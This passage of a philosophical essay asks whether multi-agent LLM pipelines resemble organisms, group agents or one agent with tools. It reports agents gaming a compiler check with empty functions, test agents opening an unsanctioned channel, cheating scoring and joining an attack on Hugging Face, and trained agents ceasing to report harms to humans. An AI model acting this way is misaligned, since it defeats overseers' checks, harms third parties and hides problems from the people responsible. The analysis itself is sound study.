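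One reply is that Queller and Strassmann mean units that evolved to cooperate. In their 2016 paper, they say that each party "must have evolved to benefit its partners". They added this condition to exclude dupes, such as ants that are captured as pupae by another species and grow up to work harmoniously in its colony, or birds that raise cuckoo chicks as their own. These animals behave cooperatively, but they did not evolve to benefit the species that exploit them.

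This condition excludes the car, but it also seems to exclude most pipelines. Developers usually train a model to be useful to many kinds of user, and a lead makes use of that. Queller and Strassmann are sceptical about gut microbes for a similar reason. Much of what the microbes do for their host could be a by-product of their own metabolism, and many species in invertebrate guts spend a lot of time outside the host. A model that serves as a coding worker in one conversation and answers cooking questions in another isn't tied to any particular pipeline either.

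Avalon is a harder case, because its training did reward agents for being useful to one another. Still, one set of weights serves every role, so the weights resemble a single genome, which liver cells and skin cells use differently, more than a gene pool, which contains competing variants. Zarov and colleagues say that the shared weights function "like a gene pool" because training reinforces the roles that succeed.

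If training counts as a kind of evolution, Avalon's agents arguably evolved to cooperate. Queller and Strassmann's paper could support either answer on whether it counts. They call their definition "atheoretical" because it identifies organisms by how they function and leaves selection theory to explain how they got that way. That suggests any process with the same result should count. But their rule about dupes makes a group's history part of the definition, and the history they have in mind is natural selection.

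Another reply is that cooperation has to benefit the parts. Queller and Strassmann describe the constituents of an organism as "very extreme mutualists". This requirement excludes the car too, because an engine doesn't benefit a gearbox. Whether it excludes pipelines is uncertain, because it is unclear what would benefit a worker unless reward during training counts.

The strongest reply in favor of pipelines is that their workers, unlike gearboxes, can conflict. A worker chooses its own searches, tool calls and words, and the public goods game shows that copies of one model can act against each other's interests when the payoffs encourage it. A low conflict score is therefore evidence that a pipeline's prompts, rewards and limits on information give its workers little reason to compete. The same score is more informative for honeybees, because their workers have a reason to cheat and stop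 one another from doing it. But biologists don't require the parts to be strongly tempted to compete. A mouse's cells have almost no reason to compete, except when mutations create one, as in cancer.

Developers probably won't reduce the parts' capacity for conflict by making them simpler, as evolution often has. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues point out that intelligent parts may be more useful to a group but simpler parts are easier to control, and that parts have repeatedly become simpler when new kinds of organism evolved. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids' cells, has lost so many genes that it has little left to use in a conflict with its host. Kim and colleagues found that stronger workers often improved a pipeline's results, so developers have a reason to make workers more capable.

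### Separate rewards

A developer could create a conflict by accident by rewarding workers separately. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, analyse a system in which several agents answer the same question and a program called a router picks one answer. Suppose training rewards only the agent whose answer the router picks. Let Uᵢ be the reward that agent i can expect under this rule, and let J be the expected reward of the whole system, which is the sum of all the agents' rewards. Then

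∇ᵢJ = ∇ᵢUᵢ + ∇ᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Uⱼ,

where ∇ᵢ means the change that results from a small adjustment to agent i. The first term on the right is the effect on the agent's own reward, and the second is its effect on everyone else's. Rewarding only the chosen agent makes training follow the first term and ignore the second, so an agent can learn to take rewards from the others.

In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and agent 2's answer 20 per cent of the time. If only agent 2 is right, the system is right 20 per cent of the time, but it would always be right without agent 1. Agent 1 therefore contributes −0.8, but its reward is 0, so it isn't penalised for making the system less accurate. If both are right, agent 1 contributes 0, because the system would be right without it, but its average reward is 0.8. Under this rule, an agent benefits from being picked whenever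 it has some chance of being right, even if another agent has a better chance.

A lead that chooses one worker's answer from several is much like a router, so the same problem could arise if a developer rewarded only the chosen worker. The proof doesn't directly cover a lead that combines reports on different parts of a task. Rewarding every agent for the final result removes the bias but makes learning noisier, because each agent's reward then depends partly on random variation in the others' outputs.

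Some developers mix the two kinds of reward. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes a coder and a tester that share a reward for the quality of the finished program. The coder also earns a reward when its code passes tests, and the tester earns one when a known correct program passes the tests it wrote. A test that every program passes would earn the tester its full separate reward without helping to find any bugs. The shared reward gives the tester a reason to write tests that find bugs, but it would have to outweigh the separate reward available from easy tests.

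Neither work documents workers in an orchestrator–worker pipeline turning against one another because they have separate rewards. The clearest record of such behaviour comes from Zarov and colleagues' public goods game, where the players had separate payoffs but no lead agent.

### Standing rules against the lead's orders

Training can also give a model rules that apply regardless of the lead's instructions. If a worker interprets an order correctly and refuses it because of such a rule, more information wouldn't end the disagreement. The lead and the worker then have incompatible aims, at least for that order.

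Zarov and colleagues tested agents in simulated workplaces at different stages of training. At every stage, at least 99 per cent of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. No agent joined a cyberattack, even when other agents kept pressing it to. Wijk and colleagues investigated a real incident in which an agent declined to join an attack because it judged the act malicious, but the agents behind the attack had no authority over the one that declined.

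Claude Code's documentation describes a more ordinary disagreement, in which a teammate can reject the lead's request to shut down. The teammate may be refusing only because its work isn't finished, in which case explaining this could resolve the disagreement. None of these examples shows a worker in an ordinary pipeline refusing its own lead's order because of a standing rule.

A pipeline whose workers obeyed every order would have less conflict than one whose workers sometimes refused, so it would look more like an organism on Queller and Strassmann's scale. It would also be more dangerous if the lead gave a harmful order.

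### Passing a check without doing the task

In the Bun translation in 2026, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which satisfied the compiler's check without doing the work. They may have been pursuing a lower error count, in which case their aim had diverged from the project's, or they may have misunderstood the task and thought empty functions were acceptable as a temporary measure. Sumner's solution, telling reviewers to reject elaborate workarounds, would help in either case. A lead that relied on the compiler would also have accepted the empty functions.

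Workers can also appear to shirk when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. After joint training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell slightly, from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it.

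The two agents ran on the same weights and received the same reward for the final answer, so the reasoning agent didn't benefit at the planner's expense. The researchers traced the problem to a training formula that divides the learning signal from each run by its number of turns. If one run reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn counts for a half in the first and a quarter in the second. Training therefore tends to favour behaviour that ends the exchange quickly, and runs with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

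ReMA shows that a worker can stop contributing because of a fault in its training, without any conflict of interest. It isn't a case of a worker passing its lead's check, because a lead that read a blank reply would detect that it was blank.

### Cooperation without an appointed lead

Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated a contrasting case. Nobody had put the agents in it under a common lead. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on separate test tasks and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them began communicating through an unsanctioned channel, and roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

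One agent did become a coordinator and sent assignments to others, and some of those agents divided the work further. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. But these agents were cooperating before they had central direction. They were already sharing information when the coordinator found the channel, about ten hours after another agent had set it up.

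The agents also had something to conflict about, since each had its own task to pass. Some still ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would inform the group, sometimes under considerable pressure from other agents. The agents developed rules for sharing resources, though these sometimes broke down into conflicts. They may have cooperated so much partly because many had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they were all looking for a way to cheat the scoring. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, but the investigators didn't examine whether this was the cause.

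Some of the cooperation in an ordinary pipeline may likewise come from the workers' training rather than from the lead. The incident also shows that a group with little internal conflict can still be in severe conflict with the people responsible for it. Queller and Strassmann's two axes don't capture that conflict, because they measure only what happens among the parts.

### Whom the workers answer to

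*The social organism* has a rule against equally unified larger units. To apply it to a pipeline, we have to ask whether the workers are tied most closely to the lead, the user or the developer.

In everyday work, workers answer to the lead, which writes their briefs and receives their reports. The worker that looked up a song instead of a novel couldn't have put the user first, because it had never seen the user's request. But in Claude Code's teams, the user can talk to any teammate directly.

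By training the model, the developer influences workers in every pipeline that uses it. Zarov and colleagues' simulations suggest that training can also weaken an agent's ties to people outside its group. The table compares how often agents reported a problem to humans early in training and at the end, with 30 runs of each scenario at each stage.

| Scenario | Took part in the harm | Reported it early in training | Reported it at the end |
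|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Signing a doctored safety report | At most 1% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agents | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

The change in the second row could be due to chance, although reporting had dropped to about 37 per cent before recovering. Zarov and colleagues call the pattern "organisational insularity". They suggest that it arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting outside the group, but they haven't tested this explanation. The agents' refusals remained firm throughout, so loyalty to the group didn't replace every other restraint.

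A developer's whole population of model instances still isn't a strong candidate for the larger unit. Two rival companies might use pipelines built on the same model to prepare competing bids for a contract. The instances would share their training but work for opposing sides, which would make them much less unified than the workers inside either pipeline.

The user is a stronger candidate. If a pipeline only pursues its user's task, the user and the pipeline together may be about as unified as the pipeline alone. Under the rule, the pipeline would then be part of something larger, like the liver cell in a mouse. A pipeline that pursued its own score against the user's wishes would be more clearly separate and have a better claim to be an organism.

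## Three readings of the whole: organism, managed aggregate, or one agent with tools

Queller and Strassmann's test measures cooperation and conflict among the parts of a group, but not how many agents there are. A pipeline with high cooperation and low conflict could be an organism-like unit or an aggregate that a manager keeps in order. It could also be a single agent, the lead, that uses other model instances as tools, in which case there may be no group to classify.

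Philosophers who study group agency ask when a group acts in its own right, not just through its members' separate actions. Group agents don't have to be organisms. Companies are a standard example, and List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that deep and lasting conflicts among a company's members need not count against its agency. Queller and Strassmann would probably class such a company as a society. Philosophers disagree about how much agency requires, so not every organism is clearly an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, finds it implausible to call a sunflower an agent merely because it follows the sun, while Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, counts plants and bacteria as agents.

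### The case for an organism

In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent plans, workers search and a separate agent adds citations, all to answer one user's question. The workers have little to gain at one another's expense. The lead's control doesn't count against reading the system as an organism, because an adult mouse also has central control.

One objection is that the workers don't know what they are part of. Lewis-Martin answers it with an idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a person can form a purpose, divide it up and hand the pieces to "goal-blind" people who each know only their own. Lewis-Martin argues that a group can have a purpose even if nearly all its members are goal-blind, and that machines can take the members' places. A worker with a fresh context window fits Jonas's description almost exactly. Insects also fit it on Pettit's account. He calls ant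 colonies and beehives organic agents because each insect acts almost as mechanically as a cell while the colony adapts to changes in nest sites, food and enemies.

List argues that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and describes group agents as artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. A pipeline would combine the organization of a group with electronic members. List adds that computer scientists have mostly studied how the agents in a multi-agent system interact, and less often whether the whole system becomes an agent.

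The division of labour is the weakest part of the case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, calls specialization in today's AI collectives "often superficial", because generalist models take on their roles through prompts or by organizing themselves. Efficiency gains often come from working in parallel instead. The report also leaves open how far copies of one model can achieve more together than separately.

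This doesn't rule out the organism reading. The fraternal organisms described earlier also start as interchangeable units whose first advantage comes from numbers. But the cells of a body later develop into types that can't easily do each other's work. In Anthropic's sample configuration, the code reviewer and the test writer run on the same model, and a developer could swap their jobs by swapping their instructions.

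### A contractor with hired hands

A pipeline's workers are much like a roofer and an electrician hired by a building contractor, who tells each what to do and lets them go when the house is finished. Their work is orderly while it lasts, but they never become a group that could take on another house without the contractor.

Such a crew does not produce and sustain itself, which Lewis-Martin says a group must do to be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. This involves two conditions. The first is operational closure, meaning that the group's processes sustain one another in a loop. The second is precariousness, meaning that each process would stop or run down without the others. A university meets both, because teaching, enrolment and payroll all depend on one another.

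John and Jane, who agree to paint their house together, meet neither condition. If John hurts himself, Jane can carry on painting. It would be different if they started a company in which John finds customers and Jane paints. Jane would have nothing to paint without John's bookings, and the company would have no income without her painting.

Three workers researching separate parts of the chip shortage are like the couple painting their own house. Worker 2 keeps looking up current supply whether or not worker 1 finishes. A coding agent and a reviewer that send a program back and forth are more like the company, because each needs the other's output to continue.

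The dependence between lead and workers is lopsided. The lead creates the workers and needs their reports, but the workers don't create the lead. The user's request and the surrounding software create it, and they will create another for the next query regardless of what these workers did. Lewis-Martin allows an individual to rely on outside conditions, as a plant relies on the sun. But a plant grows its own roots and leaves, whereas outside conditions produce the pipeline's lead, which then produces the workers.

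Lewis-Martin applies the conditions more generously in another example, in which people on a beach form a human chain to throw a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer without endangering anyone else. He counts the chain as a group agent because it breaks if someone in the middle loses their grip. The people in the chain don't produce one another, just as workers don't produce a lead. If that much dependence is enough, a pipeline whose lead can't continue until every worker has returned might also qualify.

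The comparison with hired hands fits the model better than it fits a worker instance. A roofer has a life outside the job, and the model does work for many other pipelines, but an instance often starts with its brief and stops after its report. An instance that exists only to carry out one brief is closer to a tool made for the job.

### One agent with tools

The lead in the Research system starts a worker with a tool call, as it would start a web search, and gets text back. Pettit, following Thomas Hobbes, imagines a group that lets one spokesperson decide what it wants, what it believes and who does what. He notes that we could describe the result as a single agent, the dictator, who has gained power by getting others to pursue his or her desires. A lead that writes every brief and the final answer has a role similar to the spokesperson's.

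Pettit's account also makes it hard to count the workers as members. He holds that people belong to a group agent by knowingly going along with what it requires, even if only for the wages. He would hardly count someone who didn't foresee that following instructions would contribute to the group's performance. A worker with no information about any larger task fails this condition, so at best it could be part of an organic agent, as a bee is. Lewis-Martin, who accepts members that don't know the group's goal, would have no reason to exclude it.

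Chopra (2025), in *What is a Multi-Agent System?*, an article for the MIT Media Lab, supports part of the one-agent reading from an engineer's point of view. Chopra complains that researchers relabel orchestrated applications as multi-agent systems. In these applications, developers build capable agents separately and connect them through a workflow, treating interaction as an afterthought. In a genuine multi-agent system, Chopra argues, coordination emerges from the agents' effects on one another, as when traders respond to prices, and produces strategies that no central planner could have designed.

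Chopra's article draws on markets, supply chains and social movements but tests no pipelines, and it ends by recommending AgentTorch, a framework for building systems around interactions. The article's standard for what counts as multiple agents is also very demanding, since an army with a strict chain of command contains many agents even if every strategy comes from the top. The argument is more convincing about where a pipeline's coordination comes from than about how many agents it contains.

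By List's definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. A worker that reads search results, pursues the objective in its brief and chooses its next search seems to have all three, so the lead is not literally the only agent. A weaker version of the "one agent with tools" reading is still tenable, in which the workers take their aims from the lead. Nothing the pipeline does requires us to suppose that the whole is a further agent.

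List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. Zhang and colleagues' study of contradictory figures provides some evidence. Single agents flagged about a third of the conflicts for which they had read both figures, while groups that had to delegate flagged only about a fifth. The groups' lower rate is puzzling if we treat each group as one agent that knows whatever its workers have read. It is easier to explain if we look only at the lead's context, which usually didn't include both figures.

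The one agent may also be larger than the lead. The philosopher Carol Rovane, as Lewis-Martin summarizes her view, holds that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to being rational, which means resolving conflicting beliefs, accepting what one's beliefs imply and ranking options consistently. A group of people can share such a commitment, so perhaps several model instances could too. The pipeline would then be one agent spread over several context windows.

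Lewis-Martin objects that groups almost certainly lack the mental states this definition seems to require. He also argues that a commitment can't separate a group's members from outsiders who merely support it. A simpler problem for pipelines is that, in most of them, only the lead can compare the workers' reports, so any commitment to resolving contradictions between them is probably the lead's alone.

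### Three failures in one run

Suppose a city's transport office asks a pipeline whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Worker 1 researches costs, worker 2 researches batteries and worker 3 looks at other cities' experience. Worker 3 crashes before reporting. Worker 1 bases its cost estimate on a battery life of 8 years, while worker 2 reports 12. Then the lead's history grows too long, so the software truncates it and the lead loses its plan. The table shows what to expect on each reading.

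| Failure | Organism | Managed aggregate | One agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 3 crashes | The other workers adjust what they do to cover the gap | The lead finds a replacement while the others stick to their own jobs | The lead treats the crash as a failed search and tries again |
| Workers 1 and 2 disagree | The workers compare their sources and settle on a figure | Each worker leaves its report as it is, and the lead decides | The lead weighs two pieces of evidence |
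| The lead loses its plan | Other parts have kept the plan or can rebuild it | The workers finish their current jobs and then have nothing to do | The lead consults its notes or starts again |

The organism column describes something like a honeybee colony. A pipeline that doesn't match that column in the last row could still resemble a more centralized organism, such as a mouse, which couldn't recover lost memories from its liver.

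Published systems mostly handle a crash as a contractor or a tool user would. If Workers 1 and 2 had to keep to their own sub-tasks, as E3-Orch's workers do, they would leave the gap alone. The lead might repeat its request, as one did in Stojanovska and colleagues' study after a website blocked its worker. Cursor, however, designed its coding system so that other agents could recover a failed agent's work, which is closer to what a colony does.

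The lead might not notice the disagreement about batteries, in which case none of the columns would describe what happens. Leads in Zhang and colleagues' study usually missed contradictions between workers' reports. The city could easily receive a cost estimate based on a battery life of 8 years and, two pages later, a statement that batteries last 12. Workers that can message each other, like the teammates in Claude Code, could settle the figure themselves, but they would first have to discover that they disagree.

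After the third failure, the Research system's lead can reread its saved plan, as a forgetful person rereads a notebook, which fits the one-agent reading well. The workers couldn't restore an unsaved plan, because each has only its own brief. In a dynamic workflow, the plan is in the program, so the workers would carry on even if the lead forgot it. That doesn't fit any of the columns neatly, because no agent is managing the work and the workers aren't preserving the plan either.

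The last two columns differ very little for the first two failures, but they differ on what the workers do when the lead has no further instructions. A tool does nothing until somebody uses it. A research worker finishes its search and stops, which is only slightly more independent. A Claude Code teammate can pick its own next task and even refuse to shut down, so it seems much more like a member of a crew. The 2025 Research system therefore best fits the weaker version of the one-agent reading, and Claude Code's teams are better described as managed aggregates.

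### Whether the whole has aims the lead lacks

If everything a pipeline pursues is something its lead pursues, the case for a separate group agent is weak. Companies, by contrast, often have aims that the people in them don't share. Lewis-Martin points out that strikes make sense only because workers' aims can differ from the company's, and he claims that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died. Giving a pipeline's lead a different model also made little difference in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But the new lead had the same tasks and role, so the aims survived because people outside the group had fixed them.

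Members can also combine their judgements into a view that none of them holds, which List mentions as an extreme case. Suppose the three workers each judge whether the buses meet three conditions, and each would recommend buying only if the buses met all three. The software takes a majority vote on each condition and recommends buying if all three pass. If each worker rejects a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the software recommends buying although no worker would.

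| | Affordable | Reliable in winter | Depot can charge them | Recommends buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The group recommends buying, although every worker would advise against it. If the workers had also voted on the purchase, the group would have accepted all three conditions but rejected the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit uses a smaller example of this kind to show that a group can't simply decide every issue by majority vote and remain rational. He suggests checking each vote against the earlier ones and reconsidering when they clash. The resulting view is the group's own because the members had to construct it, whereas a dictator's view exists before the group adopts it.

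When a pipeline has an ordinary lead, there is no need to attribute a separate mind to the pipeline. The lead reads the reports and writes the recommendation, so the pipeline's conclusions are also the lead's. The case for a separate mind would be stronger if the lead decided less and a procedure combined the workers' judgements. But a fixed voting rule wouldn't be enough for Pettit, who requires an agent to adjust how it pursues its goals when circumstances change.

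The Research system has one small example of an aim outside the lead, because the CitationAgent runs whether or not the lead handles citations. But this is closer to a fixed step than to a goal of the whole, because the rest of the pipeline doesn't adapt if the CitationAgent fails to find a source. The fact that engineers put the stage there doesn't rule it out as a goal, since Pettit accepts that an agent can have its goals by design.

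### Whether it repairs itself

Lewis-Martin's account is about whether a group keeps its own processes going, whereas agents that fix bugs are repairing the product. A lead that replaces a crashed worker repairs part of the group, but in the usual design no worker can replace a crashed lead. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident came closer to doing this, because one of them became the coordinator though no engineer had given it the role. Their cooperation also began without a central planner, so it is a better example of what Chopra means by genuine coordination than most pipelines are.

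Some repairs make the group smaller. Lewis-Martin says that if John leaves the painting company and Jane takes over his work instead of hiring someone, the group agent disintegrates and only Jane remains. The lead in Claude Code could likewise finish its workers' tasks itself, and it might create new workers an hour later. A pipeline can therefore change from a group into a single agent and back within one job, much as a honeybee colony's organismality changes while rival queens fight.

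A stronger kind of self-maintenance would involve growth. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible process in which a collective saves resources through specialization and reinvests them in more members and further specialization. Today's pipelines have no budget of their own, so when better delegation saves tokens, the savings normally go to whoever pays the bill.

### Whether it outlasts the task

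A pipeline, like a contractor's crew, may break up when the job is done. Lewis-Martin and Pettit both reject the inference that it was therefore never a unit. Lewis-Martin argues that different agents have different timescales, and that the rescue chain existed as an individual for as long as the rescue took. Lasting longer isn't enough to make something a unit either. He discusses a crystal, which keeps its form without having to do anything. An idle worker's thread in Anthropic's Managed Agents service persists in a similar way.

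Pettit excludes rescuers on a beach from group agency because nothing about how they are organized settles what they would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child they were saving had been on a crumbling cliff instead. They have a plan for this rescue but no agreed way to make new ones. The fact that they soon go home doesn't exclude them. A group agent might not last long enough to change its mind, but it must be organized so that it could.

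The Research system does much better than the rescuers on this point. If the user asks a different question, the lead makes a different plan, using the rules of thumb for planning in its prompt. However, a single agent with a similar prompt would be just as flexible. The flexibility would support the organism reading only if it came from how the agents are organized.

Promises can help to show whether it does. *How to tell if a group is an agent*, an earlier chapter by Pettit, argues that in practice only a group's interactions with others can establish that it is an agent, and that all the group agents we recognize can make contracts and commitments. Suppose the transport office is negotiating with bus manufacturers, and the lead promises that nobody will contact the manufacturers. It then briefs worker 2 without mentioning the promise, and worker 2 emails a manufacturer to ask about batteries.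 The pipeline has broken its promise, even though the lead hasn't contacted anyone.

A company has procedures for passing a promise on to staff who weren't present when it was made, and a court can hold the company to that promise. A developer could build something similar by having the software record each promise and add it to every brief. The promise would then bind workers even if the lead omitted it from their instructions, and would still hold after the lead's history had been truncated.
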